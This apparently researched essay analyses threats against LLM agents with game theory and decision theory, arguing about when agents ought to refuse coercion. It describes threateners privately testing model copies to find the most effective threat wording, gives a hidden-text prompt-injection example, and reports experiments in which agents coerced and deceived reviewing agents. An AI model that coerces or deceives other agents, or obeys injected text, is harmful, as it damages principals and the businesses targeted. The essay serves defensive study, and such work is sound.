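# Threats against LLM agents: what giving in costs and how refusal can be made to hold

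## What is a threat, and when does an agent reward one?

A threat is an announcement that the speaker will harm someone unless that person meets a demand. Economists, strategists and philosophers have studied threats since the 1950s, mostly those involving states, kidnappers and robbers. LLM agents are a new kind of target. An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to negotiate prices, book meetings or review work for a person or organisation, called its principal.

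*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other use for the advertisements. If the agent takes Bob out of the market, Alice gets what she wanted and spends nothing. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

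The agent itself has little at stake, since the market and the reputation are Bob's. Its response depends on its training, its instructions and the code around it, most of which were set before Alice wrote. Bob can therefore decide beforehand how his agent will respond, which a shop owner with a nervous manager cannot do. But he is also exposed, because many businesses run copies of the same model. A message that works on Bob's agent may well work on others, and Alice can test messages on her own copy before sending one.

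### The baseline test

In both a threat and an offer, one party says it will do something if and only if the other party acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company with a cure to sell. We tell threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in.

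A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse for them than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber's victim would rather be robbed than shot, and without the robber nobody would have shot her, so the robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than before the salesman spoke, so the salesman's proposal is an offer. Some proposals mix the two. If Alice promised Bob $50 for leaving and $100 of hostile advertising for staying, the whole package would count as a threat, because staying would leave him worse off than the baseline.

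Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the choice of baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the modern debate, used the normal or expected course of events, but he also described a case where that baseline fails. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with what usually happens, the proposal is an offer, which can't be right. Nozick therefore used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the expected course of events differs from the morally required one.

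A simpler test is whether the target would be worse off than if the speaker had never appeared. Without the owner there would be no beatings, so the proposal is a threat, and we can reach that result without a theory of rights. The test resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline", which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) contrasts with Nozick's baseline. Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is unstable. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than last week, but has only made them a worse offer. The test also works when the speaker first does the damage and then proposes to stop. If an agent floods Bob's shop with fake orders every day and asks for money to stop for a day, it is threatening him, however normal the fake orders have become.

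Unlike a threat, a warning states a bad consequence that would follow anyway and that nobody created to extract a concession. If Alice already planned the advertisements because they bring her customers, and tells Bob's agent so, she has given a warning, and Bob may sensibly leave the market because of it. Her words could be the same as in the threat. The difference is whether she would still buy the advertisements if Bob could not respond.

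### A supplier and a regulator

Suppose a supplier tells a purchasing agent that it will stop deliveries on Friday unless the price goes up by 10%. The buyer would have received no parts from the supplier if the supplier had never appeared, so stopping deliveries seems only to return the buyer to its starting point. On that reading, the supplier has made a worse offer. The law similarly tolerates much hard bargaining. Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail* notes that everyone agrees a key employee may lawfully "threaten" to quit unless his wages rise, even when the employer is especially vulnerable.

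The answer changes once the buyer has relied on the supplier. A buyer that signed a one-year contract in January and let its other suppliers go would have had parts from somebody else if this supplier had never appeared, so on Friday it is worse off than the baseline. If the supplier still makes money at the old price and would stop only to force the new one, the announcement is a threat. If the old price no longer covers the supplier's costs, deliveries would end anyway, and the purchasing agent has received a warning with an offer attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* records a similar example from Nozick, in which a drug dealer refuses to sell to a regular, addicted customer unless the customer carries out an assault. Whether that customer is worse off than in a world without the dealer depends partly on how he became addicted. Applying the test can therefore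 require a lot of history, which an agent that sees one email and no contract may not have. Whether models can tell threats from offers even when they have the facts has to be tested.

Regulators raise a different difficulty, because their warnings can be threats by the baseline test. Suppose a data protection authority tells a company's agent that it will fine the company unless the company deletes certain records by the end of the month. Without the authority there would be no fine, enforcement takes up the authority's time, and the fine exists to make companies comply.

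Many philosophers would object to this neutral definition. Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be. A company that breaks the law arguably ought to pay, so on his view fining it may not count as a threat. Others leave morality out of the definition. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, they consider a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercive as a robber's demand, but legitimate. The neutral definition is more useful for studying incentives, since a fine and a robber's gun affect the target's choice in the same way. But under this definition, "never give in to a threat" is a bad rule for an agent unless it makes an exception for lawful enforcement, because an agent that defied every fine would cost its principal a fortune. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests where such an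 exception might lie: most parties gain from a world in which harmful conduct meets proportionate retaliation, and most lose from one in which extortion is profitable.

### The sequence and its payoffs

The same essay describes the basic structure of a threat as a game with three moves. The threatener first decides whether to threaten. The target then gives in or refuses. After a refusal, the threatener either carries the threat out or backs down.

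*D* is the value of the demand, *H* is the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat, *c* is the threatener's loss from carrying it out, and *q* is the probability that the target gives in. For simplicity, *D* is the same for both sides, although Bob's exit may be worth more to Alice than staying is to Bob.

In the essay's example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000. So *D* is 1,000, *H* is 10,000 and *c* is 500.

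| How it ends | Threatener | Target | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, target gives in | +*D* | −*D* | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −*c* | −*H* | −$500 | −$10,000 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent rewards a threat when the game ends in the second row, where the threatener finishes *D* better off than if it had made no threat. In every other row the threatener gains nothing by threatening, and in one of them it ends up worse off. Alice must choose her first move before she knows Bob's answer, so *q* matters a lot to her.

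The table assumes that a threatener who receives *D* then leaves the target alone. "Pay or I press the button" also contains a promise not to press it after payment, and a target who doubts the promise has less reason to pay.

The amounts can change if the target can retaliate. In the essay's variant, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, pressing hers costs Alice $2,500 in total and costs Bob $11,000. Her possible gain was twice her possible loss and is now two-fifths of it, but Bob also has more to lose.

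### Credibility, commitment and walk-away value

Once Bob has refused, Alice can press the button and lose $500, or back down and lose nothing. Pressing it no longer gets her the $1,000. If she cares only about the money in this one encounter, she backs down, and if Bob expects this, he can refuse without worry. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a lecture he gave in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg saw this kind of implausibility as built into threats generally, because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off or be irrational. The threatener has to make the threat plausible *enough*.

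Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes that a party will do what it has announced. How much credibility a threat needs depends on the payoffs. If Bob weighs only the money at stake today, he does better by giving in whenever the probability that Alice presses the button, multiplied by *H*, exceeds *D*. With these numbers, that means any probability above one in ten. A threat that is probably a bluff can therefore still work if the harm is large relative to the demand.

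Some threats are credible without any special effort. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of Churchill's announcement that the British would fight on the beaches, which nobody thought was the result of a fresh calculation. The policy of declaring war on Germany over an attack on Poland was harder to take for granted. Ellsberg names four techniques for making this harder kind of threat credible. The threatener can bind itself so that it can't back down. It can put up a forfeit. For example, if Alice would lose $600 by backing down, pressing the button for $500 becomes cheaper. It can leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or it can seem, and sometimes actually be, irrational.

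Binding oneself and putting up forfeits are both forms of commitment, a step that ties a party to a later action it might otherwise not take. Schelling thought commitment was central to bargaining. In an early essay, which he quotes again in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Software is well suited to making commitments. For example, Alice could set a script to buy the advertisements at midnight unless Bob's shop has closed, and give up her own access to the script. This helps her only if Bob's agent can verify the commitment.

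Reputation is a weaker substitute than it looks. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a forum post on Schelling's best-known book, explains that keeping four promises gives evidence about the fifth, but someone whose four threats all succeeded has never had to carry one out, so their record gives no such evidence. To build a record of following through, a threatener must sometimes fail to get its way and then incur *c* by carrying out the threat.

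The target can commit too. Bob can announce publicly that he never pays, so that paying would mean breaking his word as well as losing $1,000. A standing rule or disposition of this kind is called a refusal policy, and it needs to be credible just as a threat does.

Each side compares a deal with its walk-away value, meaning what it gets if they reach no deal. Negotiators call the alternative the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). A purchasing agent with a second supplier at $105 has no reason to pay the first one $110. An honest offer is meant to beat the other side's walk-away value without changing it. A threat lowers that value: before Alice spoke, no deal meant that Bob kept his $10,000, and afterwards it may mean that he keeps nothing. The two then have a sort of common interest in avoiding the damage, and Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, thought bargaining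 strictly needed no more than that. A negotiator that notices only that both sides prefer the deal to the alternative can therefore mistake a concession to a threat for an ordinary compromise.

### Coercion beside persuasion, deception and prompt injection

Coercion here means using threats to control what another party does. A threat is only one way to get Bob's agent to leave the market, and a defence against one way may not stop the others. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents against one another in tasks such as code review and meeting scheduling. Their paper, *Inter-Agent Influence*, distinguishes three ways to influence an agent by how each changes the target's decision.

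In persuasion, the influencer supplies arguments, information or framings, and the target comes to prefer the requested action. Alice might show the agent accurate figures for a shrinking market. In deception, the influencer gives the target false premises. Alice might claim that the city has withdrawn Bob's licence. In coercion, the influencer changes the target's incentives by threatening penalties and sometimes imposing them. Smith and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent can experience harm, but an agent does have tasks to finish, tools it depends on and scores to keep up, and a threatener can put any of these at risk. In their experiments, the coercing agent had tools that could cause operational trouble for the target or expose a named human to reputational and financial harm. The target saw the consequences in system alerts, which gave the threats some credibility.

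Prompt injection differs from a threat. An attacker hides text in a web page or document, and the model that reads it mistakes the text for an instruction. "Bob has decided to close the shop" in white letters on a supplier's page might be enough. The agent is confused about whom it works for and doesn't weigh a harm against a demand. A refusal policy gives no protection, since the agent never recognises a demand from an opponent. Smith and colleagues set aside the related practice of jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that a model drops its safety rules, because others have studied it at length.

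The categories overlap in practice. A bluff is a threat that includes a lie, and a false warning is a lie that puts pressure on its target as a threat does. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be wrong in a different way from a false warning about harm from some other source, and more wrong. An agent that checks the facts can completely expose a false warning, but if it faces a committed threatener, checking only confirms that the danger is real.

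The overlap also makes giving in hard to observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, Nozick counts a target as coerced only if it complies partly to make the announced harm less likely. In Kiener's example, a victim who thinks the gun is a toy and hands over his wallet out of pity has not been coerced. In Smith and colleagues' study, most of the models that coerced made explicit threats, but the overseeing agent never cited those threats as its reason for approving a request. This does not settle whether the threats had any effect, because an agent's stated reasons may not reflect why it acted. Alice sees only whether Bob left the market. If his agent had already decided to close the shop because of rising rents, and closes it the day after her message, she will probably conclude that the message worked.

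## Why does giving in invite more threats?

If Alice concludes that her threat worked, she will raise her estimate of *q*, the probability that a target like Bob gives in. That estimate largely determines whether she threatens anyone again.

### When a threat pays

Suppose Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat if the target refuses. She gains *D* with probability *q* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected profit is

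*qD* − (1 − *q*)*c*

This is positive when *q* > *c*/(*D* + *c*).

Suppose Alice demands 100 from an agent, and carrying out her threat would cost her 25 and do the agent 300 in harm. Threatening is profitable for her if the agent gives in more than 20% of the time (25/125). She gains an average of 37.5 per threat against an agent that gives in half the time, and loses an average of 12.5 against one that gives in one time in ten.

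The harm *H* doesn't appear in the condition because Alice makes no money from the damage itself. A larger *H* helps her only by making targets more willing to pay. Her own cost, however, directly affects how often targets must give in for her to break even. In the earlier button example, she demanded $1,000 and pressing cost her $500, so she breaks even if Bob gives in a third of the time. Once Bob has a button too and pressing costs her $2,500, she needs him to give in 71% of the time.

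Once a committed threat has arrived, giving in costs the target 100 and refusing costs 300. An agent that considers only the current message therefore gives in every time to save 200. Its *q* is 1, and anyone who learns this can earn 100 per message. The agent may be right about each message and still lose heavily overall, because no one would send the messages if it didn't pay.

### Two policies compared

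Some people will carry out a threat even against a target that never gives in, perhaps because they hate Bob or want to make an example of him. Let *r* be the share of would-be threateners who threaten and carry out the threat whatever the target's policy. The others threaten only when they expect to profit.

If an agent always gives in, every would-be threatener threatens it, and it loses *D* each time. If it never gives in, only the determined ones threaten it, so it loses *rH* on average per would-be threatener. The agent therefore loses less by refusing when *r* < *D*/*H*, which is one third here. With twelve would-be threateners, an agent that always gives in loses 1,200. An agent that refuses loses 900 if three of the twelve are determined and 1,800 if six are.

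Real agents will often fall somewhere between the two policies. The table shows what happens if 10% of would-be threateners are determined.

| How often the agent gives in | Threatener's average profit | Who threatens | Agent's average loss per would-be threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | +100 | Everyone | 100 |
| Half the time | +37.5 | Everyone | 200 |
| One time in four | +6.25 | Everyone | 250 |
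| One time in ten | −12.5 | The determined 10% | 28 |
| Never | −25 | The determined 10% | 30 |

An agent does worst when *q*, the rate at which it gives in, is just above the break-even point of 20%. An agent that refuses three threats in four still attracts as many as one that always gives in, but it suffers the threatened harm most of the time, so it loses more on average. A developer who cut an agent's concession rate from 90% to 30% would double its average loss, from 120 to 240. Refusing more often reduces the loss only once *q* falls below 20% and the opportunists stop making threats.

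An agent that gives in one time in ten loses less than one that never gives in, because it sometimes avoids the harm a determined threatener would inflict. But the difference is tiny, and it disappears if threateners overestimate *q* or find a kind of threat that works more often than average.

### What the comparison assumes

The result assumes that would-be threateners know and believe the agent's policy, and that opportunists gain nothing from a refusal. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) reports similar conditions for governments that refuse to negotiate with hostage takers, from a 1988 model by Lapan and Sandler. In that model, refusal works if the government's pledge is credible, information is complete, the terrorists gain only from a successful negotiation, and the government spends enough on deterrence to stop the operations themselves from succeeding. The article calls each of these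 assumptions suspect in practice. Terrorists who gain publicity or martyrdom from a failed negotiation, for example, count toward *r*. Estimating *r* among kidnappers and ransomware gangs requires field evidence.

The comparison also makes giving in look better than it is, because it holds the demand fixed at 100. If an agent pays whenever paying is cheaper than the harm, Alice can demand 299, and refusal is then the better policy for almost any *r*. The number of would-be threateners may also grow, since an agent that pays gives others a reason to threaten it.

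However, the comparison uses averages, and a small business may not survive its first loss of 300. Paying could be sensible for such a business even when *r* is well below one third.

The conclusion can change completely when a threat costs nothing to carry out. Suppose Alice has copied Bob's customer records and threatens to publish them. Publishing is nearly free, so her break-even *q* is close to zero, and even an agent that refuses 99 times in 100 doesn't make her lose money. If she and everyone like her also publish after each refusal, *r* is close to 1, and refusing costs more than paying whenever *H* exceeds *D*. (Payment may not buy much either, because Alice still has the records.)

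Bluffing makes threats worthwhile for more people, but it also reduces the target's average loss from refusing. Let *b* be the probability that Alice carries out her threat after a refusal. Her average loss from a refusal falls from *c* to *bc*, so she breaks even if the target gives in with probability *bc*/(*D* + *bc*). If she follows through one time in five, that is about 5% instead of 20%. But the target now loses only 60 on average by refusing, which is less than the 100 demanded, so the agent should refuse even if it cares only about the present message.

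Committed threats remain the hard case because refusing is the policy that loses less before any threat arrives, as long as *r* is below one third, but giving in loses less once a committed threat has arrived. Under some decision theories, the agent should refuse even then. An agent that only compares the consequences of its next move needs another reason to refuse, which could be its reputation.

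### The chain-store game

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a game in which reputation has no effect in theory, although intuitively it should. A chain store has branches in twenty towns. One town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If a competitor enters, the chain store either accepts it or starts a price war that hurts both. The store stands for the target of a threat, the competitors for the threateners, and a price war for what happens when the target refuses and the threat is carried out.

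Game theory rules out the obvious strategy of fighting the first few competitors so that the rest stay away. In the last town, there are no later competitors to deter, so the store does better by accepting the competitor, who knows this and enters. In the nineteenth town, a fight can't affect what happens in the twentieth, so the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all twenty competitors enter unopposed. An agent in this position would pay 100 to each of twenty threateners, all of whom could work out in advance that it would pay. Selten called the result a paradox because he expected well-informed people to ignore the theory and fight.

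In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) traced the result to the unrealistic assumption that every competitor is certain of the store's payoffs. They added a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it benefits from fighting. A strong store always fights, so a single concession proves that the store is weak, and every later competitor enters. A weak store therefore has good reason to fight too, because a price war loses it money today but a concession would bring competitors into all the remaining towns. Competitors foresee this and stay out.

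The competitors in this model face the same choice as Alice. A competitor gets *b* if the store accepts it, *b* − 1 if the store fights, and nothing if it stays out (this *b* is a payoff, unrelated to bluffing). It enters when the probability of acceptance exceeds 1 − *b*. This is the profit condition in different units, with *b* equal to *D*/(*D* + *c*), or 0.8 in the worked example.

One of their examples sets *b* at one half and the probability of a strong store at one in ten. While more than four competitors remain, even a weak store would fight any of them, so none enters. The fourth from last also stays out, because the store is still unlikely to give way. The third from last enters, because a weak store would fight it only one time in three. That makes the overall chance that the store gives way 60%, above the 50% the competitor needs. If the store does fight, the probability that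 it is strong rises from 10% to 25%. If it gives way, that probability drops to zero and the last two competitors enter.

In a long game, even a small chance that the store is strong is enough to deter competitors. If *b* is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps them out as long as more than ten remain. If *b* is 0.8, threatening is more attractive, and by the same formula more than 31 must remain.

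These figures assume that keeping one competitor out is worth more to the store than the extra cost of one fight. In terms of threats, *H* must be less than twice *D*. The harm of 300 in the worked example is too large to meet this condition, but 150 would meet it. According to Kreps and Wilson, the same basic pattern appears when fights are more expensive, but with a more complicated ending. A companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), similarly concludes that fighting early entrants can be rational despite its cost, because it deters others.

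Reputation helps only a target that cares about later rounds. When *D* is 100 and *H* is 150, a weak store in Kreps and Wilson's model gives in to the first challenge if it values each round less than a third as much as the one before. An LLM agent that considers only the current conversation is an extreme case, and whether agents behave that way depends on their training.

Threateners can have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a game in which a single competitor returns repeatedly and the store is unsure of the competitor's payoffs. The two sides then play something like a game of chicken, where each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give way first, even if both are almost certainly weak and both lose money meanwhile. Opportunists in such a contest behave like determined threateners for a while, so an agent's estimate of *r* from its first few encounters may be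 too high. A threatener who appears only once has much less reason to pretend to be determined.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome from a long game by adding the right small doubt, and they pointed out that game theory doesn't help with choosing which doubt to add. Slight doubt can make refusal hold, but whether real threateners have the right kind of doubt about a particular agent is an empirical question.

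### One model, many targets

Agents that run on the same model largely share a reputation, unlike chain stores, which each have their own. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how groups of AI systems can fail, many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and would therefore tend to share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases.

If a tendency to give in is one of those shared weaknesses, a concession by Bob's agent is evidence that the agents of other businesses using the same model will give in too. Bob saves 200 by paying 100 instead of suffering 300, but much of the harm falls on other businesses, which receive the threats that his payment encourages. Every business has the same incentive, so all of them may end up paying even though they would prefer a model that refused. The developer is better placed to take the whole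 loss into account because it sets the default behaviour for everyone.

This is an argument with little direct evidence behind it. Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study that specifically examined coercion between AI agents. The argument is also weaker the more businesses vary the instructions and scaffolding (the code that controls what the model sees and what happens to its answers) they give the same model, because two copies with the same weights can then respond differently to the same threat.

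### Testing threats in private

A competitor in the chain-store game can learn how the store responds only by entering a market and risking a price war. Alice can instead test her threats on her own copy of Bob's model, with instructions like the ones he probably wrote. If the copy refuses, she pays for the query but doesn't lose *c*, and Bob never finds out about the test.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that people can run the same code many times on different inputs, even before a single interaction. The report presents this mainly as a way for agents to build trust, and says researchers have yet to study it with strategic agents in the real world. It is easy to infer that a threatener could also use repeated runs to estimate *q*.

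Researchers already estimate how often a threat succeeds by repeating it. Smith and colleagues ran most of their conditions 100 times for each pairing of models and each scenario. If a threat succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. With that many runs, Alice can tell a threat that works 40% of the time from one that works 10% of the time.

Their results don't suggest that an average threat would make Alice much money. In the three tasks where one agent reviewed another's requests, telling the requesting agent to coerce raised approvals by about 6 percentage points. The increase was about 15 points when the researchers counted only runs in which the agent attempted coercion and broke no other instructions. For deception, the increases were 31 and 36 points. If threats produce only 15 extra concessions per 100 attempts, Alice loses money in the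 worked example. These numbers may slightly overstate the effect of coercion, because the reviewing agent had more chances to approve a request in those runs than in the baseline runs.

But Alice can choose which threat to send. Suppose an agent gives in to 2% of threats overall and to 60% of those with one particular wording. If Alice finds that wording, she earns 50 per threat. The *q* in her profit condition is the rate at which the agent gives in to the best threat she can find, and private testing lets her search for that threat at very little cost. An agent's average refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to how attractive a target it is. How much a long search would gain against current models remains unclear. In the review tasks, Smith and colleagues gave the coercing agent at most four messages per attempt, far fewer than a patient threatener would use.

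Her tests could mislead her too. Bob's real instructions may differ from her guess, his agent may have tools that her copy lacks, and the developer may update the model in the meantime. A provider might also notice a customer who sends thousands of draft threats.

Threats are also cheap to send. Suppose sending a bluff costs one cent and the sender demands $100. The sender profits if more than one recipient in 10,000 gives in. An agent loses nothing by refusing a bluff, but it may have trouble telling the few committed threats from thousands of empty ones.

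Committed threats could also become more common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that if offensive cyber capabilities improve and defences don't, coercion between AI systems could become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. It adds that commitment devices could make extortion more effective. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the criminals can bind themselves to restore the victim's data after payment. The report gives no measurements to support these predictions.

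### Checking that an agent refuses

Private testing also makes it harder to bluff about refusal. A weak chain store deters competitors by pretending to be strong, but an agent that would give in can't pretend for long if anyone can question a copy of it. An agent that really refuses benefits from being testable, because it doesn't have to suffer several carried-out threats to build a record. Bob can publish the model's name, his instructions and the surrounding code, and invite people to test them.

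*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares this kind of commitment to a state's refusal to negotiate with terrorists, which may lead to some deaths now but save more lives later. It also mentions that agents could in theory read one another's code, though that idea has no practical applications yet.

Tests can't establish that an agent never gives in. If it refuses the same threat 100 times in a row, its true rate of giving in could still be as high as 3%. That is reassuring if threateners need it to give in 20% of the time to break even. But if carrying out the threat costs them only 1 and the demand is still 100, they need a rate of only about 1%, and ruling that out takes roughly 300 straight refusals. The less a threat costs to carry out, the more evidence of refusal a threatener needs before she gives up. These results also apply only to the wording tested.

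Alice must also believe that Bob is using the agent he published, since he could claim to run one system while running another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output as one possible remedy. Even a perfect proof would be of limited use if Bob reads the agent's messages and can pay Alice himself.

Alice may not want to check Bob's policy at all. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a commitment never to give in harms the other player, because it removes whatever they could have gained by threatening. Alice therefore has a reason to commit before she looks, hoping that Bob's agent will see her commitment and adjust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses the danger of a "commitment race", in which parties bind themselves to incompatible courses of action. If both commit, Alice's script runs even though Bob's agent refuses,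 and she loses 25 while he loses 300. Threateners who commit without looking count towards *r*, and if they make up more than a third of the total, Bob would have been better off with an agent that paid.

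## Can it be rational to refuse a threat that will be carried out?

Suppose Alice's script is already running and will cause Bob 300 in harm unless his agent pays 100, and Alice has given up the means to stop it. Paying now saves Bob 200, but an agent known to refuse even at this point would have received fewer threats. If nobody else will ever learn what the agent did, it has no reputation to protect, and decision theorists disagree about whether paying is rational.

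### Choosing an act

Under causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic philosophy, an agent compares what each available act would cause. Alice has already sent the threat, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Paying would lose the agent 100 and refusing would lose it 300, so it pays.

A day earlier, the same agent would have committed to refusing if it could, because the commitment would have caused Alice to leave it alone. If the threat was otherwise certain to come, the agent would have spent up to 100 to make that commitment. Causal decision theory therefore supports refusal only when the agent can commit before the threat is made. An LLM agent that receives the threat in the first message of a conversation has had no chance to commit beforehand, but its developer and its principal have.

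The main rival, evidential decision theory, has an agent choose the act that it would be best news to learn it had chosen. Once a threat has been made, paying is better news than refusing, so this agent pays too. It can also be tricked into paying when there is no threat. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. An honest, infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true but has no power over the termites. He sends her a letter only if she either has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent keeps the money, because paying can't remove termites.

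### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure rather than a single physical act. If someone else runs or accurately predicts the same procedure, the agent must assume that their result changes with its own. For example, two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Alice's private copy of Bob's model is a fairly literal example of a second calculator.

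In their main blackmail case, a blackmailer holds information that incriminates both her and her target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She writes a program that, once started, sends the target a letter and publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would ruin her too, she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

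A causal agent that has received the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this.

An agent that follows functional decision theory, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona, considers what would happen if her decision procedure paid or refused on receiving such a letter. If it paid, the blackmailer would have predicted this and started the program, and Fiona would lose $1,000. If it refused, the blackmailer would have predicted that and left the program alone, and she would lose nothing. So she is disposed to refuse, and the blackmailer never writes to her.

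A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends Fiona a letter if she would refuse to pay. The case is harder when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. If Fiona's policy is to refuse, she loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she would lose if her policy were to pay. So she refuses even when she has a letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, although she then loses the $1,000,000.

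If mistakes are more common than 0.1%, Fiona pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such an error rate, evidently a slip for 0.11%.) The 0.1% limit is the demand divided by the harm, the same ratio that set how many determined threateners there could be before refusing stopped being the better policy. With a demand of 100 and a harm of 300, she would refuse as long as threateners were wrong less than a third of the time. Functional decision theory extends the earlier comparison of policies by having Fiona make it after the threat has arrived.

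Updateless decision theory gives a similar result. An agent following it picks the policy that looks best before any message arrives, then applies that policy to whatever message it receives. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own theory that also selects a whole policy, though they think choosing a policy instead of a single act matters only when several agents are involved.

### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

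Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, considers this advice insane. His *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmail target who could escape ruin by paying $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The target is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would deter nobody. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely receive such demands, but the target has received one, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

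The tiny demand makes the example vivid, but it also makes Fiona less likely to refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses only when the blackmailer errs less than once in a million cases. A reader raised a similar point, and Schwarz replied that in some possible cases the blackmailer is still reliable enough for her to refuse, and that his own objection requires only those cases.

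Defenders of refusal deny that the choice comes too late. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, argues that the target first makes the decision inside the blackmailer's prediction, and that we should ask which decision theory we would want to run if we might face blackmail. Another reader of Schwarz's post went further and suggested that the person holding the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, to which Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real.

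An LLM agent has less reason to be sure that the message it sees is real. Alice can show a copy of Bob's agent exactly what the real one would see, and she may drop the plan if the copy refuses. Even a causal agent might therefore refuse. If the real agent would otherwise pay, refusing saves Bob 100 when the message is a test and costs him an extra 200 when it is real. Refusing is then better if the chance of a test is above two-thirds, provided the agent cares about what happens to Bob outside the test.

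Schwarz and his opponents also measure success differently. Among people already facing the demand, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those known to refuse may do better because they face fewer demands. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might care about the lifetime total, but he points out that this total depends on the environment, since somebody could reward agents that use causal decision theory and punish those that use functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call such an environment unfair because it treats agents according to how they decide rather than what they do, but they admit that they have no formal definition of a fair problem.

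Their theory also has a technical gap. Fiona must work out what would follow if a mathematical function gave an answer that it doesn't give. Schwarz knows of no good model for reasoning from such impossible assumptions, and Yudkowsky and Soares list the problem as open.

Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. A causal agent that was proud or vengeful enough would refuse because it hates submitting, and blackmailers who knew this would avoid it. In the running example, the agent would have to value its pride at more than 200 to refuse. But if the threatener could do 1,000 in harm for the same demand, an agent that valued its pride at less than 900 would give in. Bob may also not share his agent's pride, so the agent could be satisfied with its refusal while he bears the whole loss.

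Much of the dispute doesn't matter for Bob, because he is choosing an agent before any threat arrives. At that point, causal and policy-based reasoning agree that he should pick one that refuses, as long as determined threateners are rare enough. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* makes the related suggestion that theories like Fiona's are best read as theories of commitment. In practice, though, an agent that thinks carefully about the consequences of its next move will find the causal argument for giving in, so Bob needs one that will still refuse after considering that argument.

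### Threateners who don't predict

Fiona refuses because the blackmailer's behaviour depends on a prediction of what she will do. She would pay a blackmailer who was determined to threaten her regardless, but only if payment would stop the attack.

The answer is less clear for mass mailings. Suppose Alice sets up the same committed threat against 1,000 businesses without studying any of them. One agent's refusal makes almost no difference to whether the campaign is profitable. But suppose 300 of the businesses use the same model and none of the others pay. If the model gives in, 30% of the targets pay, which is above Alice's break-even rate of 20%. If it refuses, she earns nothing. An agent therefore has an additional reason to refuse if it treats its copies as making the same decision, rather than considering only itself.

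A threatener might also deliberately make itself unresponsive. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argues that an agent should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. One reader objected that a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, and that if agents give way to boulders, threateners have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin replied that the driver should swerve if the boulder fell naturally, but not if somebody pushed it, or turned themselves into a boulder, because they expected drivers to swerve.

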